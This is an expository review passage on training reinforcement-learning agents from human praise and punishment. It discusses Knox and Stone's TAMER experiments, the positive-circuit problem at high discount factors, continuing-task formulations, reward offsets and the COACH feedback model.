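If praise creates positive circuits, agents that learn from it should reach the goal less often as their discount factor rises. Before 2012, six projects had used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.99, and TAMER had used 0, but no study had compared different values. Knox and Stone predicted that γ = 0 would give the best task performance and ran two experiments. In the first, they reused feedback that people had given to mountain car agents. In the second, they recruited people to train maze robots that planned at different discount factors. They published both experiments in 2012 and again, in more detail, in 2014.

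### Mountain car with fixed rewards

The mountain car feedback came from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents for the 2009 study. Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to the first 20 episodes of each person's third training run and then froze it. A new agent learned the task with the frozen model as its only source of reward. They repeated this for each of the 19 models at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, with 4,000 episodes each time. An episode ended when the car reached the top of the hill or after 400 steps, so an agent that never reached the top got the worst possible score, 400 steps per episode.

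The car's position and speed vary continuously, so the agent could not update every state as the maze planner does. It used Sarsa(λ), a standard method that estimates returns from the agent's experience, and also searched up to three steps ahead. It took a random action on about one step in ten at first, but on fewer than one in 10,000 by the last 500 episodes. Knox and Stone scored the agents on those episodes, when random actions could hardly affect the result.

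All 19 reward models led to the worst possible score at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Performance was best at low discount factors. But with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. With 16 of the models, every discount factor that produced the worst score yielded more reward than any that produced a better score. The other three models deviated from this pattern by 15 per cent or less.

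Knox and Stone also watched the γ = 1 agents for five of the models. Each agent repeated roughly the same circuit of positions and speeds until the episode ran out. The γ = 1 agents had performed well at first, for a period that varied by model, before quickly dropping to the worst possible score. A designer who stopped training early might have concluded that the agent had learned the task.

The learning method is unlikely to explain the result at γ = 1, because no behaviour can have a higher return than repeating a positive circuit forever. At γ = 0, the agent can easily learn the right behaviour because it only has to find the action with the most immediate reward. Knox and Stone are less sure about the values in between, where a different method might have found behaviour with a higher return. The results there may therefore depend partly on their choice of algorithm.

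Because each model was frozen, the agent faced the same rewards at every discount factor, and a change in its behaviour could not come from a change in the trainer's feedback. In a live experiment, a trainer may respond differently to an agent that plans ahead than to one that does not, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of γ from the effect of the feedback.

A weakness of the frozen models is that all 19 people had trained agents that maximised immediate reward, and Knox and Stone strongly suspect that trainers adjust to the agent they are training. A trainer whose agent responds directly to each key press has no reason to consider the total of her rewards over a lap. Once her model was frozen, she also could no longer punish the car when it began to circle. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) points out that TAMER and similar methods assume that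 feedback does not depend on the agent's current policy. An experiment with frozen models relies entirely on this assumption, so it cannot show whether a trainer who saw the circling would have stopped it.

### Live training in the maze

In the maze experiment, the robot planned with the discount factor under test from the first step of training, and the trainer could respond to the resulting behaviour. Knox and Stone recruited ten people for each of five values of γ (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1) and assigned them at random. Each person watched video instructions, steered the robot to the water three times with the arrow keys, and then practised training it. The actual training session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or after 300 steps, which took about four minutes. Five trips by the shortest route take 95 steps, so a robot could take many extra steps and still finish.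 Trainers whose robots performed in the top half earned 25 per cent more, which gave them a reason to change tactics if their robot was making no progress.

Knox and Stone excluded eight of the 50 people, which left 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers in the five groups. Three had given too little feedback, including two who gave none. Most of the others had mistyped the code that identified their group or had incomplete logs. Six of the eight were in the γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 groups. If any of these people stopped pressing keys because their robot seemed to ignore them, excluding them makes the high discount factors look better than they were.

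The robots planned with VI-TAMER, which revises its plan about 40 times per step. Knox and Stone fixed this rate because the program ran in the trainers' web browsers, and faster computers would otherwise have produced better plans. At this rate, a change in the predicted reward for the last move before the water can affect the robot's choice at the start of the maze within a single step. A robot that kept circling for minutes was therefore doing what its learning objective rewarded.

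A later experiment supports this reading. Knox and Stone added a pit to the maze that, like the water, ended the episode. They set γ to 0.99 and compared VI-TAMER with a weaker planner that mostly updated states close to the robot. The weaker planner was significantly more likely to get the robot to the water at least ten times (p = 0.0365, with 14 trainers using it and 16 using VI-TAMER). If poor planning had caused the failures, VI-TAMER should have failed less often. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner did better because it was less likely to find the positive circuits.

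### Success at each discount factor

The success rate fell as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone show the rates in a chart. The counts of successful robots in the table are those that reproduce their published p-values. They report no test for γ = 0.99, so for that value the table gives the range of counts that fits a steady decline.

| Discount factor γ | Trainers | Robots that reached the water five times | Reward models with a positive circuit |
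|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 1 to 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

Knox and Stone compared the groups with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the discount factor had no effect. Comparing γ = 0 with γ = 1 gives a p-value of 0.0006, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Comparing γ = 0 with γ = 0.9 gives 0.0325, which is much weaker evidence. If one more robot had succeeded at γ = 0.9, that p-value would have been about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

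The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant (p = 0.4444), but the test had little statistical power. With only eight trainers at γ = 0.7, at least four of their robots would have had to fail for the p-value to drop below 0.05. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer full myopia to a discount factor of 0.7. Knox and Stone originally hypothesised that γ = 0 would work best, but in the 2014 version they predict only that low discount factors will do better than high ones.

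The perfect score at γ = 0 may also be partly due to luck. A fully myopic agent behaves the same whether or not the task ends at the goal, so Knox and Stone's later experiment with a continuing maze repeated this condition exactly. Fewer γ = 0 robots succeeded in that experiment. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.289), though Knox and Stone also suggest the later trainers may have been less able.

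### More praise, fewer arrivals

Robots that never reached the water had received more praise, relative to punishment, than robots that did. Knox and Stone divided each trainer's total positive reward by total negative reward and plotted the ratios for each discount factor. In every group they could draw a line with all the robots that never arrived above it and all the others below it, though they chose its position after seeing the results. At γ = 0 every robot arrived, so there was nothing to separate. Even so, one would expect trainers reacting to failure to punish failing robots more than successful ones, which is the opposite of this pattern.

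As the circuits argument predicts, the line was also lower at each higher discount factor. A ratio of praise to punishment that was harmless at γ = 0.7 could keep a robot from reaching the water at γ = 0.99.

Trainers gave less positive feedback at high discount factors. At γ = 0, all ten gave more positive than negative reward. At γ = 0.7, five of the eight did, two gave more negative reward, and one gave equal amounts. At γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most trainers gave more negative reward. Across all 42 trainers, the rank correlation between the discount factor and the ratio of positive to negative reward was −0.54, where −1 would mean the ratio always fell as γ rose. Among trainers whose robots reached the water at least once, the correlation was −0.76.

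Knox and Stone suggest that a high discount factor pushes trainers towards punishment and may also allow only those who praise sparingly to succeed. This selection would explain why the correlation is stronger among trainers whose robots arrived, but not why it exists among all 42 trainers, since that group includes those who failed. Because Knox and Stone assigned people to discount factors at random, the robots' behaviour probably changed how people trained them, unless the uneven exclusions distorted the comparison.

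VI-TAMER's learning process also makes it difficult to train a far-sighted robot with praise alone. The reward model starts by predicting zero everywhere, and the trainer cannot reward the robot for reaching the water until it gets there. Before then, she may praise its first few correct moves. If she stays silent when it steps back, the robot can earn the same praise again by stepping forward, while the model predicts almost no reward in the unexplored cells ahead. The step back is unprofitable only if its punishment exceeds γ times the praise for stepping forward again. Trainers at high discount factors therefore need more punishment to get the robot to explore, even before the size of the reward for arriving matters.

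### How common positive circuits were

After the sessions, Knox and Stone searched each trainer's final reward model for positive circuits. The maze is small enough for an exact check. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83.3 per cent). A preview of the results in the 2014 article gives 86.6 per cent, which does not match the count.

All ten trainers at γ = 0 produced a reward model with a positive circuit, yet all ten robots reached the water five times, because a circuit does not harm an agent that ignores later reward. But if a designer planned with one of these models at γ = 1, the robot would stop reaching the water, as the car in the first experiment stopped reaching the hilltop. Feedback that successfully trains a myopic agent may therefore be unsuitable for a far-sighted one.

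Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still created at least one positive circuit. The seven models without any came from trainers whose positive reward was less than 0.63 times their negative reward. Two of the seven trainers at γ = 1 ended with no positive circuit, though only one robot at that setting reached the water five times. The search covered only the final models, so it may have missed circuits that trainers removed late in the session, after those circuits had used up most of the steps.

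The count includes every circuit with positive reward, however small. The reward model has a term that applies to every cell, so frequent praise can slightly raise the predicted reward even for cells the robot has never visited. Pushing against a wall in such a cell could then count as a positive circuit. A circuit with so little reward matters at γ = 1 but would hardly matter at γ = 0.9. The 83.3 per cent is therefore the share of models that would fail at γ = 1, and the share at a lower discount factor is probably smaller.

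Ho and colleagues obtained a similar figure without relying on predictions for unjudged moves, because their teachers rated every possible move of the virtual dog. For circuits that passed through the garden, the researchers used each teacher's own opinion of whether a dog would accept the scolding for the praise that followed. By this measure, 36 of the 39 teachers created at least one positive circuit. This result agrees with Knox and Stone's, so the high count in the maze is unlikely to be merely a product of the reward model.

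### Replications and limits

No other research group appears to have directly replicated or contradicted either experiment in published work. The closest independent test is a live experiment by Ho and colleagues. Its task was different and its teachers used a sliding scale instead of two keys, but its reward-maximising learners also often failed to reach the goal. However, the experiment compared different kinds of learner rather than a series of discount factors, so it supports the explanation but does not confirm how quickly performance falls as γ rises.

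Knox and Stone's later experiments offer some further support. In one, 16 people trained VI-TAMER robots in the maze with the pit, in episodes and at γ = 0.99. Those who gave relatively more praise again tended to have less success, though the correlation could be due to chance (−0.43, p = 0.099). In the other, 18 people trained robots with the weaker planner in the original maze under the same conditions, and the correlation was −0.50 (p = 0.035). Both experiments used the same keys and similar instructions, and recruited trainers through the same website. They are therefore weak evidence of how people would train a physical robot, or of what they would do with an interface that let them set the size of each reward directly.

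The sessions in the main maze experiment were also short, ending after five arrivals at most, so praise had little time to fade as it did in Ho and colleagues' longer experiments. Trainers who worked with the same robot for days might leave fewer positive circuits, but a robot that circled from the start would never perform well enough for its trainer to start withdrawing praise.

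## Treating the task as continuing

Heavy discounting makes an agent ignore most of its future reward, which keeps it from avoiding the goal. Knox and Stone also tried letting reward continue after the agent reaches the goal. They used the continuing version of their maze, in which the robot returns to the start when it reaches the water.

### What changes at the goal

The planner needs only one change. The last move, which in the episodic maze is worth only the predicted reward for arriving, is now worth

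R̂(s, a) + γ · V(start)

*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) treats episodic and continuing tasks as one endless process in which each transition can have its own discount factor. In an episodic task, the transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next has a discount factor of 0, so the return excludes all reward from later episodes. Treating the task as continuing gives that transition the usual discount factor, γ.

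Take again the robot one step from a goal that pays 10, beside a circuit that pays 0.5 per step. Suppose that each of the 18 moves leading up to the last one also earns 0.5. A robot that keeps finishing the maze has a return from the start of

V(start) = 0.5(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁷) + 10γ¹⁸ + γ¹⁹ · V(start)

because after 19 moves it is back where it began. At γ = 0.99 the first two terms add up to about 16.6 and γ¹⁹ is about 0.826, so V(start) is about 95.6. The last move is then worth 10 + 0.99 × 95.6, or about 105, while circling forever is still worth 50.

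| Discount factor γ | Finish, episodic | Finish, continuing | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 105 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 1,005 | 500 |

In the continuing task, the returns from finishing and from staying on the circuit both grow as γ rises, and their ratio approaches the ratio of their average rewards per move as γ approaches 1. The robot earns 19 points in 19 moves by finishing, an average of 1 per move, compared with 0.5 on the circuit.

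A designer could get the same behaviour in an episodic task by changing the value of the terminal state. Knox and Stone point out that the continuing version is equivalent to setting this value to the expected return from a fresh start, provided the agent estimates that return accurately. In the example, the terminal state would have a value of 95.6 instead of 0, as if the robot stayed there forever and received about 0.96 per step. They suggest that some reward after the goal may also be closer to how animals live, since an animal that finishes one activity can gain something from another.

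A designer could instead add a fixed bonus for reaching the goal, but would have to guess how generous the trainer will be to set its size. The value of a fresh start adjusts automatically. If a more generous trainer raised every reward by 1, V(start) would rise from 95.6 to 195.6.

### Why a constant offset no longer matters

In an episodic task, a constant offset b favours some policies over others because its effect depends on how long the episode lasts. In a continuing task every policy runs forever, so when γ is below 1 the offset adds

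b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

to the return of every policy from every state. If one policy had a higher return than another before, it still does, and by the same margin. In the example at γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises the return for finishing from 105 to 205 and for circling from 50 to 150.

This gives a quick way to compare a route with a circuit. If 0.5 is subtracted from every reward in the example, the circuit gives no reward, while the route gives none for 18 moves and 9.5 for the last. Finishing is therefore better at every discount factor γ below 1. It would still be better if the trainer had given only 1 for arriving, though in the episodic task that reward keeps the robot away from the goal at any γ above 0.5.

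However, trainers praise some moves more than others, so human praise is not a constant offset. The proof shows that adding a constant positive offset does no harm, but a circuit could still yield more reward per step than the route to the goal.

In Ho and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the virtual dog's teachers rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Treating the task as continuing solves the problem for these teachers. If each correct move earns 1, no behaviour can average more than 1 per step. A dog that walks the four moves to the house and starts again earns that maximum, while the six-move lap through the garden averages a third of a point per step. Another 16 teachers approved of the dog whenever it was on the path, whichever way it was walking. Pacing up and down the path then also earns 1 per step, so the teacher has to break the tie by giving extra reward for entering the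 house.

Treating the task as continuing fails if the trainer gives no reward along the route. Suppose she gives 1 for arriving and nothing for the 18 moves before it, while a circuit near the goal earns 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, finishing is worth about 5.8 in the continuing task, well below the 50 for circling. A trainer who rewards only success therefore still has to make sure that little else earns reward.

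### Live training in the continuing maze

Knox and Stone repeated their maze experiment with the continuing version and the same five discount factors. They recruited 25 people for each discount factor, and after exclusions had 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23 trainers at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Sessions lasted until the tenth arrival or 450 steps, but to match the earlier experiment they began by analysing only the first five arrivals within 300 steps.

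Success was highest at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. In the episodic maze, success had fallen steadily as the discount factor rose, and at most three of seven robots had succeeded at γ = 0.99. Only the difference between γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 came close to significance (p = 0.0574). With about 20 trainers in each group, moderate differences among the other settings could have gone undetected.

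The drop at γ = 1 is expected because, without discounting, an endless task gives an infinite return to any behaviour that earns positive reward on average, so return can no longer be used to distinguish finishing from circling. Designers usually avoid γ = 1 in continuing tasks for this reason, and Knox and Stone kept it only for comparison.

The relation between praise and success also changed. In the episodic maze, the robots that never reached the goal had received the most praise relative to punishment. In the continuing maze, more praise went with more success at γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9, with rank correlations all above 0.59. At γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 the correlations were positive but not significant. Praise may not have caused the success, since a robot that does well gives its trainer more to praise. But trainers no longer had to be sparing with praise for a far-sighted robot to succeed. Among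 trainers whose robots reached the goal all five times, the balance of praise and punishment showed no trend across the discount factors below 1 (correlation −0.06, p = 0.66).

Knox and Stone ran the episodic and continuing experiments at different times, so they did not assign trainers to the two versions at random. But more capable trainers are unlikely to explain the improvement. At γ = 0, where the versions are identical, the later group did slightly worse. Another 22 people who trained robots in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99 did at least as well as the 23 in this experiment.

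Knox and Stone describe the γ = 0.99 result as the first time live human reward successfully trained an agent that looks far ahead. An earlier project also used γ = 0.99, but its 5-millisecond steps made the agent effectively short-sighted.

### When the agent updates only nearby states

VI-TAMER keeps revising the value of every state in the maze, which no planner could do in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tested AVI-TAMER, a weaker planner that mostly updates states close to the robot.

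AVI-TAMER simulates a sequence of 40 moves from the robot's current cell, updates the values of the moves along it, and repeats this until the robot has to act. It chooses the simulated moves with Upper Confidence Trees, a search method that favours moves with high estimated values but also sometimes picks moves it has tried less often. After each real step, the planner restarts its search from the robot's new position, because the reward model may have changed, but keeps the values it has already learned. A cell a few moves away receives many updates, while a distant one may receive none. Many common learning methods, including Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), have the same bias towards nearby states.

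In the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, robots using AVI-TAMER were less likely to reach the water ten times than robots using VI-TAMER (p = 0.0001, with 19 and 22 trainers respectively). The shortest route to the water takes 19 steps. Robots using AVI-TAMER took a mean of 272 steps to reach it for the first time (median 250), compared with 93 (median 70) for robots using VI-TAMER.

AVI-TAMER also made fewer updates, a median of 589 per step compared with 4,800 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the difference. Each cell offers four moves, so every extra step quadruples the number of possible sequences. Four times as many updates would extend the planner's exhaustive search by less than one step. They attribute the failures mainly to which states the planner updates.

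In their explanation, the planner initially gives every move a value of zero. When the trainer's reward is mostly positive, each update tends to raise the value of a nearby move, while moves the planner has not reached stay at zero. Familiar cells then have higher estimated values than unfamiliar ones, so the robot returns to them and the planner updates them again. In the worked example, with γ = 0.99, the planner would value a familiar circuit at almost 20 after 50 rounds of updates. The true value at the start of the route is 95.6, but part of that value depends on cells the planner still values at zero.

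The trainer cannot easily correct this because she can only judge moves that the robot makes. The robot needs accurate predictions to find the water, but it has to reach the water to learn them.

Knox and Stone found some evidence for this explanation by replaying four training sessions through both planners. AVI-TAMER often had not updated the cells far from the robot's experience, so their values were still zero. They did not test the explanation directly, for example by changing the initial values and training new robots.

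### Why offsets still affect learning

The proof about constant offsets applies to the true returns of policies, but a robot acts on its current estimates of those returns. An offset can therefore make the best policy harder to find, even when it doesn't change which policy is best.

Potential-based shaping shows how large the effect can be. In a continuing task, a designer can produce an offset of b by giving every state the potential Φ = −b/(1 − γ), because the extra reward for each move is then

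γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = b

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial values equal the potentials. The same is true of the planner's updates. At γ = 0.99, an extra reward of 0.5 on every step is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of −50. An agent that starts from zero and receives this reward therefore behaves like one that receives no extra reward but starts by valuing every action at −50, so it is pessimistic about anything it has not tried. A constant potential of −50 would not work in an episodic task, where terminal states must have a potential of zero.

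*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) applies this idea to neural networks, whose initial values are usually close to zero. A positive offset makes the agent conservative, which helps when it learns from a fixed set of recorded data and should avoid actions the data do not cover. A robot that still has to find the water needs a negative offset, which encourages it to explore.

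A large offset also makes small differences in value hard to estimate. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states in a cycle, where one move gives a reward of 3 and the other two give none. At γ = 0.99 the states are worth about 101, 99 and 100. Only the differences matter for choosing actions, but the agent must learn the common value of about 100 separately for each state, and small errors in that value can hide the differences.

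To fix this, they estimate the average reward and subtract it from every reward. In the three-state example, this leaves values of about 1, −1 and 0. They also trained a Q-learning agent to accept or reject jobs in a queue, adding a different constant between −8 and 8 to every reward in each run. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently depending on the constant, while the version that subtracted the average behaved much the same each time.

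In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) found similar effects in larger tasks. They added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks and subtracted it when scoring the results. Almost every combination of task and algorithm did worse, sometimes worse than random behaviour. Subtracting the average reward made the algorithms insensitive to such offsets, but only partly prevented the decline in performance at very high discount factors.

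Subtracting the average reward could plausibly correct for a generous trainer, but both studies used programmed rewards. A human trainer's average changes as she and the agent adapt to each other, and early in training the estimate would be based on only a few key presses. The method is also unsuitable for episodic tasks. Naik and colleagues describe a maze with a reward of −1 per step, where subtracting the average would make every reward zero and leave the agent no incentive to reach the goal.

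The agent could also start with high values, so that it tries unfamiliar actions until they prove worse than expected. Knox and Stone argued against this in 2013. A robot that explores everything would repeatedly act against its trainer's feedback, which would tire and confuse her, and it would lose the quick learning that makes human reward attractive. The reward model also keeps changing. If the planner resets its values to high numbers at every step, it discards what it has learned, and if it sets them only once, the optimism soon wears off. In 2014 Knox and Stone were more open to mild optimism, or to starting the reward model at an estimate of the trainer's average reward, but they tested neither idea.

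### Whether continuing still helps a weaker planner

With AVI-TAMER in the original maze, Knox and Stone found no significant difference between the continuing and episodic versions in how many robots reached the goal ten times, how many trips they completed, or how soon they first reached the goal (all p > 0.49).

Robots in the continuing maze seemed to retain what they had learned better. Eleven of them took the shortest route at least once in their first five trips, and four of those later relapsed into longer routes, compared with seven of nine in the episodic maze (p = 0.0923). Knox and Stone suspect that trainers give more praise after a perfect trip, which is riskier in an episodic task because it makes staying in the maze more attractive. They also suggest that the episodic version had an offsetting advantage, since a trainer can succeed there by punishing everything.

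The result was clearer in mountain car. Knox and Stone reused the 19 frozen reward models and the same Sarsa(λ) agent, but sent the car back to a starting state whenever it reached the hilltop. The continuing version did better at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, and the difference was always statistically significant. The advantage was 4.7 steps per episode at γ = 0.3 and 153.3 at γ = 0.99.

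The car still performed poorly at high discount factors. It did best at γ = 0.7, where it was 8.4 steps faster on average than the fully myopic car, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.246). Performance declined steadily as γ increased further and was especially poor above γ = 0.9.

Lack of feedback near the goal cannot explain this decline, because the trainers had watched their original agents reach the hilltop many times. The car also tried random actions, so it had some chance of reaching unfamiliar states. Knox and Stone attribute the decline to local updating, but the feedback came from people who had trained fully myopic agents. Under some of the resulting reward models, the car may earn more per step by repeating a loop of states than by reaching the hilltop, in which case a perfect planner would also fail. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

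Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for present applications because agents in complex tasks will usually have to update locally. They think far-sighted learning in continuing tasks is the more promising direction for research.

### A maze with a pit

In many tasks an agent can fail sooner than it can succeed, as a car can crash long before it reaches its destination. Knox and Stone represented such tasks with a maze that had a pit closer to the start than the water was. In the continuing version, reaching either the pit or the water sent the robot back to the start.

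In the episodic version, constant punishment would drive the robot into the pit. In the continuing version, a reward of −1 on every step gives every policy a return of −100 at γ = 0.99, so the robot has no reason to prefer either the pit or the water until the trainer distinguishes between them.

Knox and Stone randomly assigned trainers to one of the two planners and one of the two versions, all at γ = 0.99. After exclusions, 15 people used VI-TAMER in the continuing version and 16 in the episodic one, and 14 people used AVI-TAMER in each version. Every session lasted 450 steps. The table shows which robots did better and the p-value for each measure.

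| Comparison | Better | Reached the water ten times | Trips completed | Steps to first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-TAMER: continuing or episodic | Continuing | < 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 0.0128 |
| AVI-TAMER: continuing or episodic | No clear difference | 0.4401 | 0.5823 | 0.4593 |
| Continuing: VI-TAMER or AVI-TAMER | VI-TAMER | 0.2635 | 0.0574 | 0.0257 |
| Episodic: VI-TAMER or AVI-TAMER | AVI-TAMER | 0.0365 | 0.0615 | 0.5222 |

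The first row is the best evidence that treating the task as continuing helps a far-sighted agent, because Knox and Stone randomly assigned trainers to groups that differed only in the version of the task. The second row shows no such benefit for the weaker planner. Knox and Stone expected the pit to widen the gap between the two versions for AVI-TAMER, because trainers could no longer succeed by punishing everything, but the results did not show this. With 14 trainers in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

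Knox and Stone suspect that AVI-TAMER did better in the episodic version because it failed to find positive circuits that VI-TAMER found. The two planners took a similar number of steps to first reach the water, so AVI-TAMER's advantage was mainly in reaching it repeatedly. In the continuing version, where a trip to the water is more likely to have the highest return, VI-TAMER, the stronger planner, did better.

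A designer should not rely on a weak planner to prevent circling, since any improvement in planning could bring it back. Once the learning objective favours reaching the water, better planning helps the agent get there.

In both versions, AVI-TAMER did better in the maze with the pit than in the original maze. Knox and Stone suggest that the pit may have been a nearer destination that drew robots out of familiar cells, and that they received feedback on the way. They warn against reading much into this comparison, because the two mazes had different groups of trainers.

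### When later reward should count

Wan and colleagues describe several situations in which the continuing version fits the task. Sometimes nobody can reset the world, as in managing a shop's stock. Sometimes the agent can decide when to reset. For example, a cleaning robot tangled in cables might choose when to ask someone to put it back on its charging dock. In other tasks the conditions for a reset are fixed but the rewards after it still matter, as in a maze that a robot will run repeatedly.

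The task is different when a trainer wants a robot to come to her once and then stay. An agent that treats this task as continuing counts reward from later trips that it will never make, so Knox and Stone's remark about tricking the agent applies. The trick can still be worthwhile, because the trainer judges the robot by whether it arrives, not by how accurately it predicts future reward.

The agent must treat a reset as an ordinary move with consequences, and this can make failure more attractive. Wan and colleagues compared agents trained on continuing and episodic versions of five simulated walking tasks. A fall or a flip reset the robot and, in the continuing version, carried a 10-point penalty. Most agents trained on the continuing version reset more often but earned more reward per step, because the gain from walking faster outweighed the penalty for occasional falls. In one case, a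 humanoid robot trained with the SAC algorithm reset about 164 times in 10,000 steps, compared with about once for its episodic counterpart.

In an episodic task, positive reward makes an agent avoid every ending, which is harmful if the ending is a goal but useful if it is a fall. Treating the task as continuing removes both effects, so the designer or trainer has to make the penalty for failure large enough. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for a reset from 1 to 100, the humanoid's resets fell from about 215 to 2 with almost no loss of other reward. The larger penalty also reduced resets in most, but not all, of their other tests.

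When a physical robot is trained in episodes, someone has to return it to its starting position after each one. Without these resets, the robot must also learn to get back by itself. Wan and colleagues found that learning without resets was much harder in several of their tasks, partly because agents got stuck in poor positions and partly because they visited a much larger range of states. Random resets, on as few as one step in 10,000 in some tests, often improved the results considerably.

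## Maximising only immediate reward: what it solves and what it costs

Continuing tasks make far-sighted learning safer only if the agent can plan well, which few agents can do in large tasks. A fully myopic agent does not plan, so it is easier to build and has no incentive to circle, but the trainer must judge every move.

### Learning without adding up reward

At γ = 0 an action's return is its immediate reward, so

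Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a)

and the reward model is already the value function. At higher discount factors, the agent has to estimate R̂(s, a) + γV(s′), in which V(s′) is its own current guess about later reward. That guess changes as the agent learns, and again whenever the trainer changes her mind about a move further along the route. A myopic agent only has to predict the labels that come from her key presses, which is supervised learning. Knox and Stone point out that designers can then use well-developed methods for selecting a model, whereas research on choosing features for value functions is less mature. The agent also doesn't need to know where its actions lead or what happens after the goal.

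Further steps round a circuit add nothing to the return, so the agent has no reason to turn away from a well-rewarded last move.

A myopic agent can still walk in circles if the trainer's feedback rewards it for doing so. If a teacher approved whenever a myopic dog was on the path, as some did in Ho and colleagues' first experiment, the dog would have no reason to prefer going forward to going back. Extra reward for entering the house would give it a reason only on the last tile before the house, because a myopic agent does not consider later rewards when it chooses an action.

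### Discount factors in earlier systems

Designers who write the reward function themselves rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. The six projects that used human reward before Knox and Stone's experiments, other than TAMER, mostly chose lower values:

| Project | Type of task | Discount factor γ |
|---|---|---|
| Isbell and colleagues, 2006: an agent in a text-based online community | Continuing | 0.7 |
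| Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008: the cake-baking robot Sophie | Episodic | 0.75 |
| Suay and Chernova, 2011: a robot | Continuing | 0.75 |
| Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010: a robot trained by voice | Episodic | 0.9 |
| León and colleagues, 2011: a robot | Continuing | 0.9 |
| Pilarski and colleagues, 2011: control of a prosthetic arm | Continuing | 0.99 |

Knox and Stone had to ask the researchers for three of these values. They write that nobody had identified the pattern before, and they offer the positive circuits problem as a justification for it. In the two episodic projects, heavy discounting would have given some protection against this problem. At γ = 0.75, circling forever is worth only four times the reward per step, so a fairly modest reward for arriving can make the goal worth more than a circuit next to it. At γ = 0.9, the reward for arriving must be more than ten times the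 reward per step.

The prosthetic arm also discounted heavily in real time, despite its γ of 0.99, because its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds. At that γ, a reward loses half its weight in about 69 steps, which is a third of a second for the arm and 55 seconds for the maze robot. The maze robot would need a γ of about 0.2 to discount as heavily per second as the arm did.

The step length also determines how attractive a circuit is. At γ = 0.99, endless steady praise has the same value as 100 steps of undiscounted praise, which is half a second of praise for the arm and 80 seconds for the maze robot.

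### Why adding up good advice can fail

If the trainer has already taken an action's consequences into account, as TAMER assumes, an agent that adds up her judgements counts the same consequences repeatedly.

Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 10 and every other move gives 0. A perfect trainer scores each move by the best return possible from that move onward, discounted by 0.9 per step. In the cell next to the goal, she gives 10 for entering the goal and 8.1 for stepping back. In the cell behind that, she gives 9 for stepping forward. An agent that always takes the move with the highest score walks straight to the goal. An agent that treats the scores as reward and adds them up at γ = 0.9 gets 10 for finishing and about 85 for stepping back and forth forever. Any γ above about 0.18 keeps this second agent from the goal.

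This trainer's scores are all positive because the agent can still reach the goal from every position, so she has been neither mistaken nor generous. The problem arises only when the agent adds the scores together.

### COACH: feedback relative to current behaviour

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested TAMER's assumption that feedback does not depend on the agent's current policy. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

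The dog followed a script in which it behaved as described for two episodes, and in the third every dog behaved like the "alright" one. After each step the trainers moved a slider, which the researchers coded from −50 (strongest punishment) to +50 (strongest reward), with "do nothing" at zero. The table shows the trainers' responses to the first step of the third episode, which was the same in all three groups.

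| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The group with the bad dog differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Because the researchers also told trainers how good the dog was, some of the effect may come from that description rather than from watching the dog.

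MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better or worse it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Both values on the right assume that the agent keeps following its current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8, and the agent almost always takes the first. The second action then has an advantage of 3, so the trainer should praise it, although it isn't the best action. Once the agent has learned to take the third, the second has an advantage of −3 and the trainer should punish it, while the third has an advantage of 0 and no longer needs praise. Animal trainers similarly reward partial improvements and later stop rewarding them, give stronger rewards for larger improvements, and reduce rewards as a habit forms.

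The advantage fits the data only roughly. A dog whose behaviour stays alright has an advantage of zero, yet trainers gave it clearly negative feedback. Trainers of Ho and colleagues' scripted dog also kept praising correct steps after days of perfect performance, when those steps would have had zero advantage. Trainers seem to respond to both the agent's present behaviour and the behaviour they want.

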